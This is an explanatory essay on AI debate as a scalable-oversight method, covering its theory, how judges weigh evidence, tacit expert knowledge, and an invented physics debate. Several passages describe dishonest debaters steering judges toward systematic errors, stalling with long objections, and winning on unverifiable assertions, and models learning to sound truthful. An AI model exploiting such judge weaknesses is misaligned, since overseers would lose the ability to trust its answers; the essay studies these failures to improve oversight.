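# AI debate when the decisive step rests on expert intuition or taste

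## How does an AI debate turn a hard question into one a judge can answer?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which earns a reward. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, and knows less than the debaters. Debate is one of several methods called scalable oversight. UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) describes their common aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

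Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. People already face this problem when they have to rate a program but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

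### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for this. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Nobody in the training process needs to know the true answer, so a debater is rewarded for telling the truth only if doing so helps it win.

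Under the original rules, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the true answer to one debater, called the honest debater, and a false answer to the other, called the dishonest debater, so that they can measure how often the judge is right.

The debates are meant to train the debaters, which can be copies of one model. The model plays against itself many times and shifts towards whatever wins, much as Go programs improve through self-play. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running a debate. Because human time is limited, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

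Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a model that lies will keep losing to a copy of itself that exposes the lie, and training will push it towards honesty. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which could be true for some questions and judges and false for others. They concede that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but reply that the debater faces an equally skilled opponent that is rewarded for exposing any trick.

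Michael and colleagues tested what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with what they called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experimenters gave the expert the wrong answer half of the time. The experts were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, arguing about short stories that the judge could read only in brief quotations. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent is meant to expose. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, however, judges did equally well in debate and consultancy. The comparison also favours debate. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), consultancy is probably a weak baseline because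 the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. An ordinary AI assistant may well be right more often than that.

### One path through the tree

An opponent could expose lies and still leave the judge with far too much to read. The 2018 paper uses a question about where to go on holiday to explain why this need not happen. Alice, the first debater, suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no reply.

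The full case for Bali is a tree in which every claim has objections and every objection has replies. The debate followed only one path down that tree, so the judge never compared beaches or considered what Alaska is like in February. The path is still evidence about the rest of the tree because Alice wanted to win and chose the passport as her best line of attack. If that objection fails, the others would probably have failed too. This inference is only as reliable as Alice's ability to find her best objection. It also requires a rule that a debater who abandons one line of argument for another, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

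Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, summarized the same idea on Daniel Filan's podcast in 2021. One debater has a tree of argument in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the second debater ends at a sound leaf, the judge has grounds for trusting the whole tree.

Counting primes is a clean example of decomposition, which means breaking a claim into sub-claims that together imply it. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob names a quarter, and after n splits a single number remains. The judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 30, the range holds more than a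 billion numbers, but the judge does only thirty rounds of addition and subtraction and one primality test.

Irving and colleagues generalise the example with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. A judge working alone computes H(q). If one AI system may supply a supporting argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class known as NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle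 questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The theorem assumes perfect play on both sides, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy. It doesn't address whether real models could learn to play nearly that well, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that work on scalable oversight should centre on learning. Later protocols relax some of the assumptions about the debaters, but the judge's role at the end of the game stays much the same.

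### A dispute about code

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through a case closer to what AI systems do now. A developer wants to train a model to write large pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, normally reviewed before they are accepted). Careful expert review of every pull request during training would cost too much, so one debater writes the change and the other reviews it.

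The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step on that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), claiming that the library function does not behave as the coder described. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system, the one real users depend on, runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number.

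The debate began with "is this change correct?", which takes an expert and a good deal of reading to answer, and ended with "which version does production run?", which a judge can answer without either. The judge still has to accept the steps connecting the two questions. A version mismatch means the coder can no longer rely on the documentation, but it does not alone prove that the function misbehaves. A coder who knew that the two versions treat this call identically would say so, and the debate would turn to that claim. The version number settles the original question only because a competent coder, who has every reason to raise such an objection, does not raise one.

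### What the judge has to bring

The prime-counting debate ends with a test on one number, and the dispute over the code ends with a version number. The final claim is the sub-claim at which a debate stops, and the judge must settle it directly. No rule of debate breaks that judgement into smaller steps. If one did, the judge would still have to settle a smaller final claim alone. In the formal theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise represent human judgement as an oracle, a device that takes a question and returns an answer in a single step. The model leaves out how the person arrives at the answer.

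So the judge has to be good enough at evaluating the final claims, and those claims must contain something the judge can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the extreme case of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. No amount of argument helps there, because the judge has nothing to check.

When the judge has some basis for a decision, accuracy on each final claim need not be high, as long as it is better than chance and the errors are random. If 101 people judge the same claim with independent errors, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is 40 per cent, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite to make the point that majority votes improve weakly good judgement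 and worsen weakly bad judgement. They suspect that debate as a whole behaves similarly, improving on judges above some threshold of ability and amplifying the biases of judges below it, though they call this only an intuition.

Systematic error is therefore the main concern, and it is harder to rule out than it seems. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters will steer them towards. A judge might be wrong about only one ordinary question in a hundred, but if a dishonest debater learns which kind of question that is, it could end a large share of its debates on questions of that kind. The judge must be more accurate than chance, and not consistently biased towards the false answer, on the final claims that skilled debaters actually lead it to.

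### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge may lean toward an answer before hearing any arguments. The probability the judge gives an answer before the debate is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

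In the pull request example, with made-up figures, the change looks tidy and the judge gives only a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the reviewer's answer that it is broken. The judge then looks up the version and finds a mismatch. If such mismatches turn up in 90 out of 100 disputes of this kind when the change is broken, and in 2 out of 100 when it works, the likelihood ratio is 90/2, or 45. The odds become 45 to 9, or 5 to 1, so the posterior is about 83 per cent and the reviewer wins. If the mismatch had been only twice as probable for a broken change as for a working one, the odds would have moved to 2 to 9, the posterior would have been about 18 per cent, and the coder would have won with a broken change.

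In these terms, a counterintuitive truth is a true answer with a low prior. If the judge starts at even odds, any likelihood ratio above 1 in favour of the true answer is enough to make the judge favour it. If the prior is 10 per cent, the ratio must be above 9, and if the prior is 1 per cent, it must be above 99. If the debate does not produce evidence that strong, the judge will still favour the opposite answer, because it was more plausible at the start.

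Michael and colleagues had their judges state probabilities before the first argument and after each round. In 91 per cent of the debates, the starting probability was between 45 and 55 per cent, because the judges had no opinions about a story they had not read. This keeps the experiment clean but almost entirely excludes counterintuitive truths. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested such truths with questions on which about half of the judges start from a false general belief. A judge who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research than the truth, that it restricted an existing market. Irving and colleagues had raised the worry in 2018 that if one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood the judge already believes,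 her opponent Bob's best argument may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

The version number could overturn a strong prior because neither debater controlled it. A debater's bare assertion is much weaker evidence when the opponent can assert the contrary just as fluently. Suppose the reviewer's last objection is instead that the design of the change will make the program unmanageable within a year. An experienced engineer might see this at a glance and be right, but the judgement would be tacit, meaning that the engineer could not give reasons a non-expert could check.

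Proponents of debate saw this difficulty early. Irving and colleagues observed that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and that debates about these concepts are hard to conduct. Barnes told Filan that debate works badly, or at best very inefficiently, for knowledge of the form "this heuristic has worked on everything I have seen", because checking it would mean going back through everything the model had seen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) finds that AI alignment research itself includes many such "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. What happens to a debate when only an expert can judge its final claim?

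## What makes an expert's judgement tacit, and how much of it can be put into words?

An engineer who sees at a glance that a design will become unmanageable might be unable to explain why, or might simply not have bothered. A judge can't tell which, because in both cases the engineer gives a verdict without reasons. If the engineer could explain the verdict, a debater can look for the unstated reasons and break the verdict into sub-claims. If nothing further can be said, the verdict itself becomes the final claim in the debate. How often debates end that way depends on how much of their expertise people could put into words if they had to.

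### Polanyi and Collins

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher and summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to list the features they used. Polanyi argued that they attend from the features to the face, meaning that they rely on the features without focusing on them. If they focus on each feature in turn, they lose sight of the whole face. He thought scientific discovery relied on the same ability, because researchers have to sense that a problem is promising before they have results to show that it is.

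Polanyi also argued that a stated rule does not replace the skill it describes. A cyclist stays upright by steering into the fall, along a curve that depends on the angle of lean and the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. Even a rule that people can follow deliberately takes judgement to apply. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) cites food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

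In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because of how people happen to deal with one another. The expert may be keeping a secret, assume that everyone knows, or not realise that a detail matters. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found none that had succeeded using written sources alone.

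Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Human physiology prevents cyclists from balancing by the physicist's rule, but a machine that could steer fast enough might be able to follow it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins's example is riding a bicycle through traffic, which depends on what other road users take a gap or a glance to mean, and this differs from one city to another. He considered this kind the hardest to make explicit because the norms keep shifting as people use them.

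### What a debater could do with an unexplained judgement

Collins's categories describe why an expert leaves knowledge unstated. A judge in a debate needs to know whether a debater could state it, and the answer does not follow his categories. The objection that a design will become unmanageable could rest on any of four things.

Perhaps the engineer has noticed that two parts of the program write to the same record but hasn't mentioned it. This is relational knowledge, and the debater only has to state it. Debate may even draw out such reasons better than ordinary consultation does, because a debater about to lose has a strong incentive to search for them, while a busy expert who trusts their own judgement has very little.

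An expert's reasons might be possible to put into words, but very long. Suppose the design will fail because of how it interacts with four hundred other functions, each of which takes a page to describe. A debate can spare the judge from reading all of those pages if one of the debaters can find the one with the flaw. This doesn't work for obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

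The engineer may instead have watched dozens of designs succeed and fail, and learned to tell the two kinds apart without learning any description of the difference. A debater can show the judge those designs and how they turned out, which might teach the judge something. But the debater can't break the engineer's judgement into smaller claims, because the engineer never learned it as a set of claims.

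Finally, "unmanageable" might mean only that experienced engineers in this field would hate to maintain the program. In that case their reaction is the standard, and there is no further fact for a debate to uncover. A debater can predict the reaction and cite similar code that these engineers have praised or rejected. A judge from outside the field can check those citations but cannot tell whether the program resembles the cited code in the ways that insiders care about.

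A judgement can move between these cases. A skill may seem teachable only through examples until somebody works out how to describe it, and a shared taste may turn out to follow a few simple preferences that nobody had listed. So an expert's sincere statement that a judgement can't be explained any further is weak evidence that it can't be.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The best-known example in the debate about decomposition is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Alex Zhu's post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story in which he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house number x such that the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, in which fractions are nested inside the denominators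 of other fractions, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem, and had then asked himself which one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the story on a podcast as a case against the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces and thinking about each piece separately. Shah, whom Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*, said such answers seem to need "magic flashes of intuition", which do not sound like they can be split up.

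Zhu raised a related doubt about HCH, a theoretical scheme in which a person answers a question by passing sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Some proposals for supervising AI require this tree of people to know, in effect, everything that the AI system knows. Zhu saw no reason to expect explicit verbal reasoning to reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, because no later mathematician has reasoned in his style. But he accepted that verbal reasoning is enough to verify the results, because other mathematicians have since proved most of them.

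This concession makes Ramanujan a weaker example against debate than against HCH. The people in an HCH tree have to produce the insight, whereas in a debate the AI systems produce it and the judge only has to check it. The house puzzle shows how the check could go. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

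(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, whose solutions come from the continued fraction for √2. That fraction generates a series of approximations to √2, including 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. In each of these, the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short, and 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. A judge who knows school algebra can confirm that answer without knowing how anyone thought of it.

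Ramanujan's flash of insight may also have been less mysterious than it sounds. Continued fractions run all through his work, and a mathematician who had spent years on them could plausibly see the link to Pell's equation within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who worked through the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, does not believe that results just "came to" him. According to Berndt, Ramanujan had written down before he reached Cambridge that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two ways, which a famous anecdote has him noticing on the spot.

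Long reasoning that an expert has compressed through practice may still be hard to unpack. Someone replying to Zhu's post guessed that the people in an HCH tree would have to reverse-engineer a Ramanujan-like theorem prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. They thought this could take far more effort than the original computation, perhaps more than any polynomial function of it, because it might require new theory. They also suggested a weaker scheme, in which the overseers distrust any computation they can't understand with the resources they have. A judge could do the same, but would then ignore the expert whenever the expert knows something the judge can't follow.

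Harth doubts that intuition is a separate way of thinking. It is usually defined as knowledge acquired without conscious reasoning, which covers catching a ball without being aware of calculating its path and knowing simple products without consciously computing them. It also covers a mathematician who feels sure of a conjecture and finds a short proof two minutes later, since the proof came too late to produce the feeling. Yet nobody would appeal to intuition for the conjecture once they had the proof. Harth concludes that people say "intuition" when they cannot explain a result afterwards, however they arrived at it.

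Harth concludes that if there is only one way of thinking, then all of it is like intuition, because the brain delivers results and hides nearly all the steps. Decomposition is therefore still limited, even without the special faculty that Shah's example seemed to require. Harth calls the hidden computations primitives, a term he borrows from another writer for mental operations that a person experiences as single steps. Unlike a beginner, a chess professional has primitives that turn a position into a feeling for how promising it is. Decomposition can divide a problem until each piece matches a primitive the person already has, but it cannot divide the primitive.

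A scheme built on decomposition must therefore either give people new primitives or rely on the ones they already have. Developing new ones usually takes talent and years of practice, which Harth considers out of reach for both debate and HCH. An expert judge starts with a better set, but the debate cannot expand it much.

Harth's argument is sound about what a judge lacks, but it leaves open how much that matters. Someone who hasn't memorised a large product can still work it out from smaller ones, and a judge who lacks Ramanujan's feel for Pell's equation can still follow the algebra. A missing primitive blocks a debate only when no chain of steps available to the judge reaches the same conclusion. Such a chain exists for a proved theorem, but nobody may have one for the hunch that an unproved conjecture deserves three years of work.

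A reader of *Intuition* replied that it is more surprising that people can observe any of their own thinking than that they can't explain some of it. A calculator does arithmetic without explaining its answers, and it is much easier to build a neural network that classifies images than to get that network to explain itself. If the same holds for AI debaters, a model could be right about the engineer's design and have no better access to the reasons than the engineer does.

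### Chick sexers and clinicians

Hatcheries that sell egg-laying hens want to separate male and female chicks on the first day, when the two look almost identical. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy, and that they say in many cases they have no idea how they do it. The skill therefore became a standard example of expertise that people can gain only through experience.

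Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put an expert chick sexer's judgement into words. Biederman had looked at photographs of the relevant anatomy on and off for nearly two decades without finding the difference between males and females. He and Shiffrar then observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and had him circle the critical area in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a pinhead-sized structure was rounded outwards in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

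They tested the rule on students and faculty members with no experience of the task. Everyone judged 18 pictures, half of them showing males, without learning which answers were right. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and judged the pictures again in a new order. The novices as a whole averaged 60.5 per cent correct on their first attempt. On the second, the instructed group scored 84 per cent, while the group without instruction fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

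The novices' errors also became more like the professionals'. Before instruction, the two groups mostly found different pictures hard, and the correlation between their scores across pictures was 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82. The sheet seems to have conveyed much of what the professionals were using, including what misled them.

The instruction did not turn anyone into a professional. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and a sexer cannot press on the structure in a photograph and watch it move, as they do with a live bird. Weighting the pictures by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84 per cent and the instructed novices' to 90, both well below the level that hatcheries demand. Biederman and Shiffrar think the remaining skill lies partly in handling the bird and partly in recognising unusual types one by one, which the professionals took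 several years to learn after they had become accurate on ordinary chicks. The study could also test the rule against a reliable answer, which many expert judgements lack, because cutting open a doubtful chick settles its sex.

A mathematical rule can also capture expert judgement, even when the expert's own account of it is wrong. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality test. Each clinician rated 861 score profiles. Clinicians generally believed that the skill lay in reading the pattern as a whole, so adding up the scores separately should work badly. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of scores that best predicted their ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

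Goldberg then compared the clinicians' ratings and the weighted sums with the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 sums were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical weighted sum had a correlation of 0.31. The same share of sums were more accurate than their clinicians when he built the sums on half the cases and tested them on the other half.

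The formula he used shows where the difference came from. A clinician's accuracy, r, is

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well the clinician's own weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the agreement between those two sums. C measures how closely the part of the ratings that the clinician's sum misses is related to the part of the diagnoses that the best sum misses, so any skill at reading whole patterns would appear there. The model's accuracy is G·Rₑ. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08, which gives the model an accuracy of 0.31. The first term of the clinician's accuracy is 77 per cent of this, about 0.24, and the second term adds a little under 0.05. So the clinicians did know something that the weighted sum left out, but departing from their own rule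 lost them more accuracy than that knowledge added.

The finding has limits that matter for debate. Averaging the judgements of all 29 clinicians gave 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling that average did not improve it. A model copies any mistake that its expert makes consistently. The test had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers, so the study leaves out whatever skill goes into noticing what to measure. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that linear models with random weights also beat human judges, as long as each predictor is coded to point in the right direction. If random weights do that well, the success of Goldberg's models is weak evidence that they captured what was distinctive in a clinician's thinking.

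Both studies turned a skill into something a debater could state in a minute, but neither statement would give the judge a reason to believe it. Eleven weights allow a judge to reproduce a clinician's rating, but only a record of diagnoses shows whether the rating is any good. The rule about rounded and pointed shapes would be just as easy to follow if it were backwards. A debate therefore needs a way for the judge to test what the expert's skill has been put into words as, in addition to the words themselves.

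### How much do stated criteria leave out?

Case studies cannot show how often a judgement rests on more than its stated reasons. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure this across seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements, most of them totals of votes and other engagement, and organised them into 42 prediction tasks. These include predicting which answer the person who asked a mathematical question will accept, which papers a conference will accept and which stories readers will vote up.

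For each task, the study compared three models, each with access to more than the last. The first uses only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The second adds criteria stated in words, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps", which a language model uses to score the text. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, with access to the earlier scores. It can pick up any regularity in the choices, including those no one could describe. The articulability gap is the difference between the third model and the second.

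The scores below give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that was not preferred, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the directly trained model scores 0.792, while programs and stated criteria score 0.665. Programs and stated criteria therefore recover 57 per cent of the trained model's improvement over guessing (0.165 out of 0.292).

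| What the model predicts | Programs only | With stated criteria | Trained directly | Articulability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Acceptance of code changes | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Votes on mathematical answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
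| Bounties for mathematical answers | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 10% |
| Accepted mathematical answers | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |
| Match with a reference approach in mathematics | 0.708 | 0.772 | 0.785 | 5% |

Spangher and colleagues report that stated criteria recover at least 85 per cent of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. The figures cover the 28 tasks for which they have a usable directly trained model. They were surprised by how well criteria such as misdirection and a well-timed reveal predicted which jokes people liked.

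The stated gap in mathematics is 8 to 26 per cent, but that range leaves out the task of matching a reference approach, where the gap is about 5 per cent in the full results. The stated range for coding, 8 to 28 per cent, also omits a task with a gap of about 1 per cent. Even so, the gap in mathematics is notable because proofs are the standard example of something a judge can check. People choosing between mathematical answers want more than correctness, and automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner accepted.

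The researchers might have missed some criteria or worded them badly. They generated criteria with four automated methods and used the rate at which new ones kept appearing to estimate how much the undiscovered ones would add. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the score appeared to level off at 0.668. Better wording added at most 0.05 on any task, and changing how the criteria were combined made no real difference. However, no expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might name something that all four methods missed.

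A more serious problem is that the directly trained model may be using clues unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position on the page or fashionable vocabulary in a paper. On 13 tasks, Spangher and colleagues subtracted everything in the model's score that a linear combination of such clues could predict. What remained beat the stated criteria on only three tasks: story upvotes, paper citations and, by a margin within the noise, one task about public comments on regulations. It did worse than the criteria on both mathematical tasks in this test. The researchers regard the other ten results as uninformative, because the subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a clue (longer stories may also be better, for example). That is a fair point, but the gap in mathematics still hasn't passed the strictest test available. Neither has the gap for paper acceptance, which the researchers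 say should not count as established.

The gaps also tended to be larger when more people made each judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. The choices of editors and prize committees were the easiest to put into words, and those of crowds of voters were the hardest. Curated lists of the best stories had no gap, while stories rated by the crowd had a gap of 43 per cent. Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which arises when a group shares norms. The correlation fits that reading but doesn't establish it, since a prize committee differs from a crowd of voters in many ways besides size.

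To find out what the stated criteria were missing, two annotators examined texts that scored highly under the directly trained model but not under the criteria. They most often noted clear writing, a twist or a wider perspective, and novelty. They could name these qualities but often found it hard to describe them further. Debaters face a similar problem when they say an idea is new, because a judge who has not read the field cannot tell whether that is true.

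The same difficulty affects the measurement. The language model that scored the criteria had already learned a great deal about jokes, proofs and papers, so it could apply a phrase like "brief, inevitable, clear argument" without further explanation. Spangher and colleagues accept that articulability depends on who is judging. A judge with less knowledge would understand less from the same words, and the gap would be wider.

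It matters whether a reward comes from stated criteria or from a directly trained model. When the two models disagreed about which paper was likeliest to attract citations, the directly trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based one. When they disagreed about which mathematical answer had been accepted, it was right 1.4 times as often. The researchers also had both models rank AI-generated answers to the same prompts. The trained model's top choices tended to do well on the stated criteria, but the answers that best met those criteria did less well with the trained model. The researchers take this as a sign that training an AI system on stated criteria alone would push it away from unwritten preferences, though they did not run such training.

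Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations for the gaps, and what remains is whatever a trained model learns from people's choices that the criteria left out. They have not shown that any person holds this as knowledge, or separated somatic from collective tacit knowledge.

We also can't tell from the data whether the choices were right. An accepted answer is one questioner's decision, a merged code change reflects the maintainers' priorities as well as the quality of the code, and citations measure attention. The unstated part of these preferences could be good judgement that people struggle to explain, or fashion and shared prejudice, and a model trained directly on the choices would learn either equally well.

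## What happens when a debate ends at a judgement only experts can make?

The following debate and its figures are invented. A laboratory cools a thin film of a new material and records its electrical resistance. Between 42 and 38 kelvin, the resistance unexpectedly drops by 8 per cent and then recovers. A funding officer who remembers some school physics has to decide whether to pay for a year of follow-up work, and asks two AI systems whether the dip is a property of the material.

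It is in fact an artefact. One of the film's contacts, a dab of silver paint holding a wire in place, cracked slightly as it cooled. The film has since degraded in air, so nobody can repeat the measurement. The lab kept only the final resistance values and a notebook.

The officer has seen from the plot that the dip is smooth and that it appeared both when the lab cooled the film and when it warmed the film again. The officer expects a fault to look like random noise, so their prior for an artefact is only 30 per cent.

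At first the debate works as it should. The honest debater says that the equipment caused the dip, and the thermometer, the meter or the contacts could be at fault. Its opponent cites the notebook, which shows that a second thermometer agreed with the first and that the meter read a reference resistor correctly throughout the run. The officer can look up both entries, and the honest debater concedes them, which leaves the contacts. The opponent notes that the lab tested them at room temperature before and after the run and found nothing wrong. The honest debater replies that a contact can work when warm and fail when cold, because paint, wire and film shrink by different amounts. The opponent accepts that this can happen but denies that it happened here.

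The honest debater then points to the curve, which falls abruptly, is slightly ragged at the bottom and recovers gradually. Its final claim is that a bad contact produces a dip of this shape. An experienced experimenter would see this at once, and both debaters agree that the answer to the original question depends on it. The officer can see the dip but can't tell whether its shape points to a bad contact.

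### Assertion and expertise

The honest debater can assert its final claim. The opponent asserts the opposite, that bad contacts produce sudden jumps and that a dip like this marks a change in the film's electronic state. A debater assigned to argue that the dip is an artefact would make the honest debater's claim whether or not it was true, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The officer's probability that the dip is an artefact stays at 30 per cent and the opponent wins, so training would reward the model for calling the dip real.

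Barnes described the same stalemate to Filan. One debater says it has tried many physics problems and found that analysing the energy works better than analysing the forces, and the other says it has tried many too and found the reverse.

Appealing to expertise does not help much, because the honest debater and its opponent both say they have learned from thousands of such curves. If the debaters are copies of one model, the opponent is telling the truth about its experience and lying only about what that experience shows. Even a perfect track record would not help the officer decide which of them to believe, because both could cite it.

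In principle, a debater could state how often its rule held in each half of its training data, and the opponent could dispute one of the figures. But as Barnes pointed out to Filan, an efficient model would not have kept those figures.

### Reasons a layperson can check

The remaining option is for the honest debater to explain the judgement in steps the officer can follow. A bad contact lowers the reading because it takes a share of the voltage that the meter is supposed to measure across the film. If the meter has internal resistance Rₘ and the contact has resistance R꜀, the meter shows only a fraction Rₘ/(Rₘ + R꜀) of the true value. For a meter with an internal resistance of 10 million ohms, an 8 per cent drop requires a contact resistance of about 870,000 ohms.

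The opponent accepts the formula but asks why a contact that measured a few ohms at room temperature should rise to 870,000 ohms near 40 kelvin and recover a few degrees below that. The honest debater now has to explain how dried silver paint cracks, how much each material shrinks, why the crack closes again and why it opens faster than it closes. Each explanation rests on more claims, some about how a technician applied the paint. The debater also has to show that a change in the film itself would not produce the same curve. The experimenter who recognises the dip does none of this, so the honest debater is building an argument that it did not need in order to reach its own conclusion.

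The honest debater's opponent has less to do. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives an example where an answer is right only if K separate facts all hold. The honest debater has to reveal all K facts, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can also raise plausible objections that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression, which for the officer was that the dip is real.

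Even a more patient officer could find it very hard to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one. Researchers at OpenAI discovered this problem when they had people play the debaters.

### Physics debates with human players

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood the physics debated puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before a judge who knew less. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

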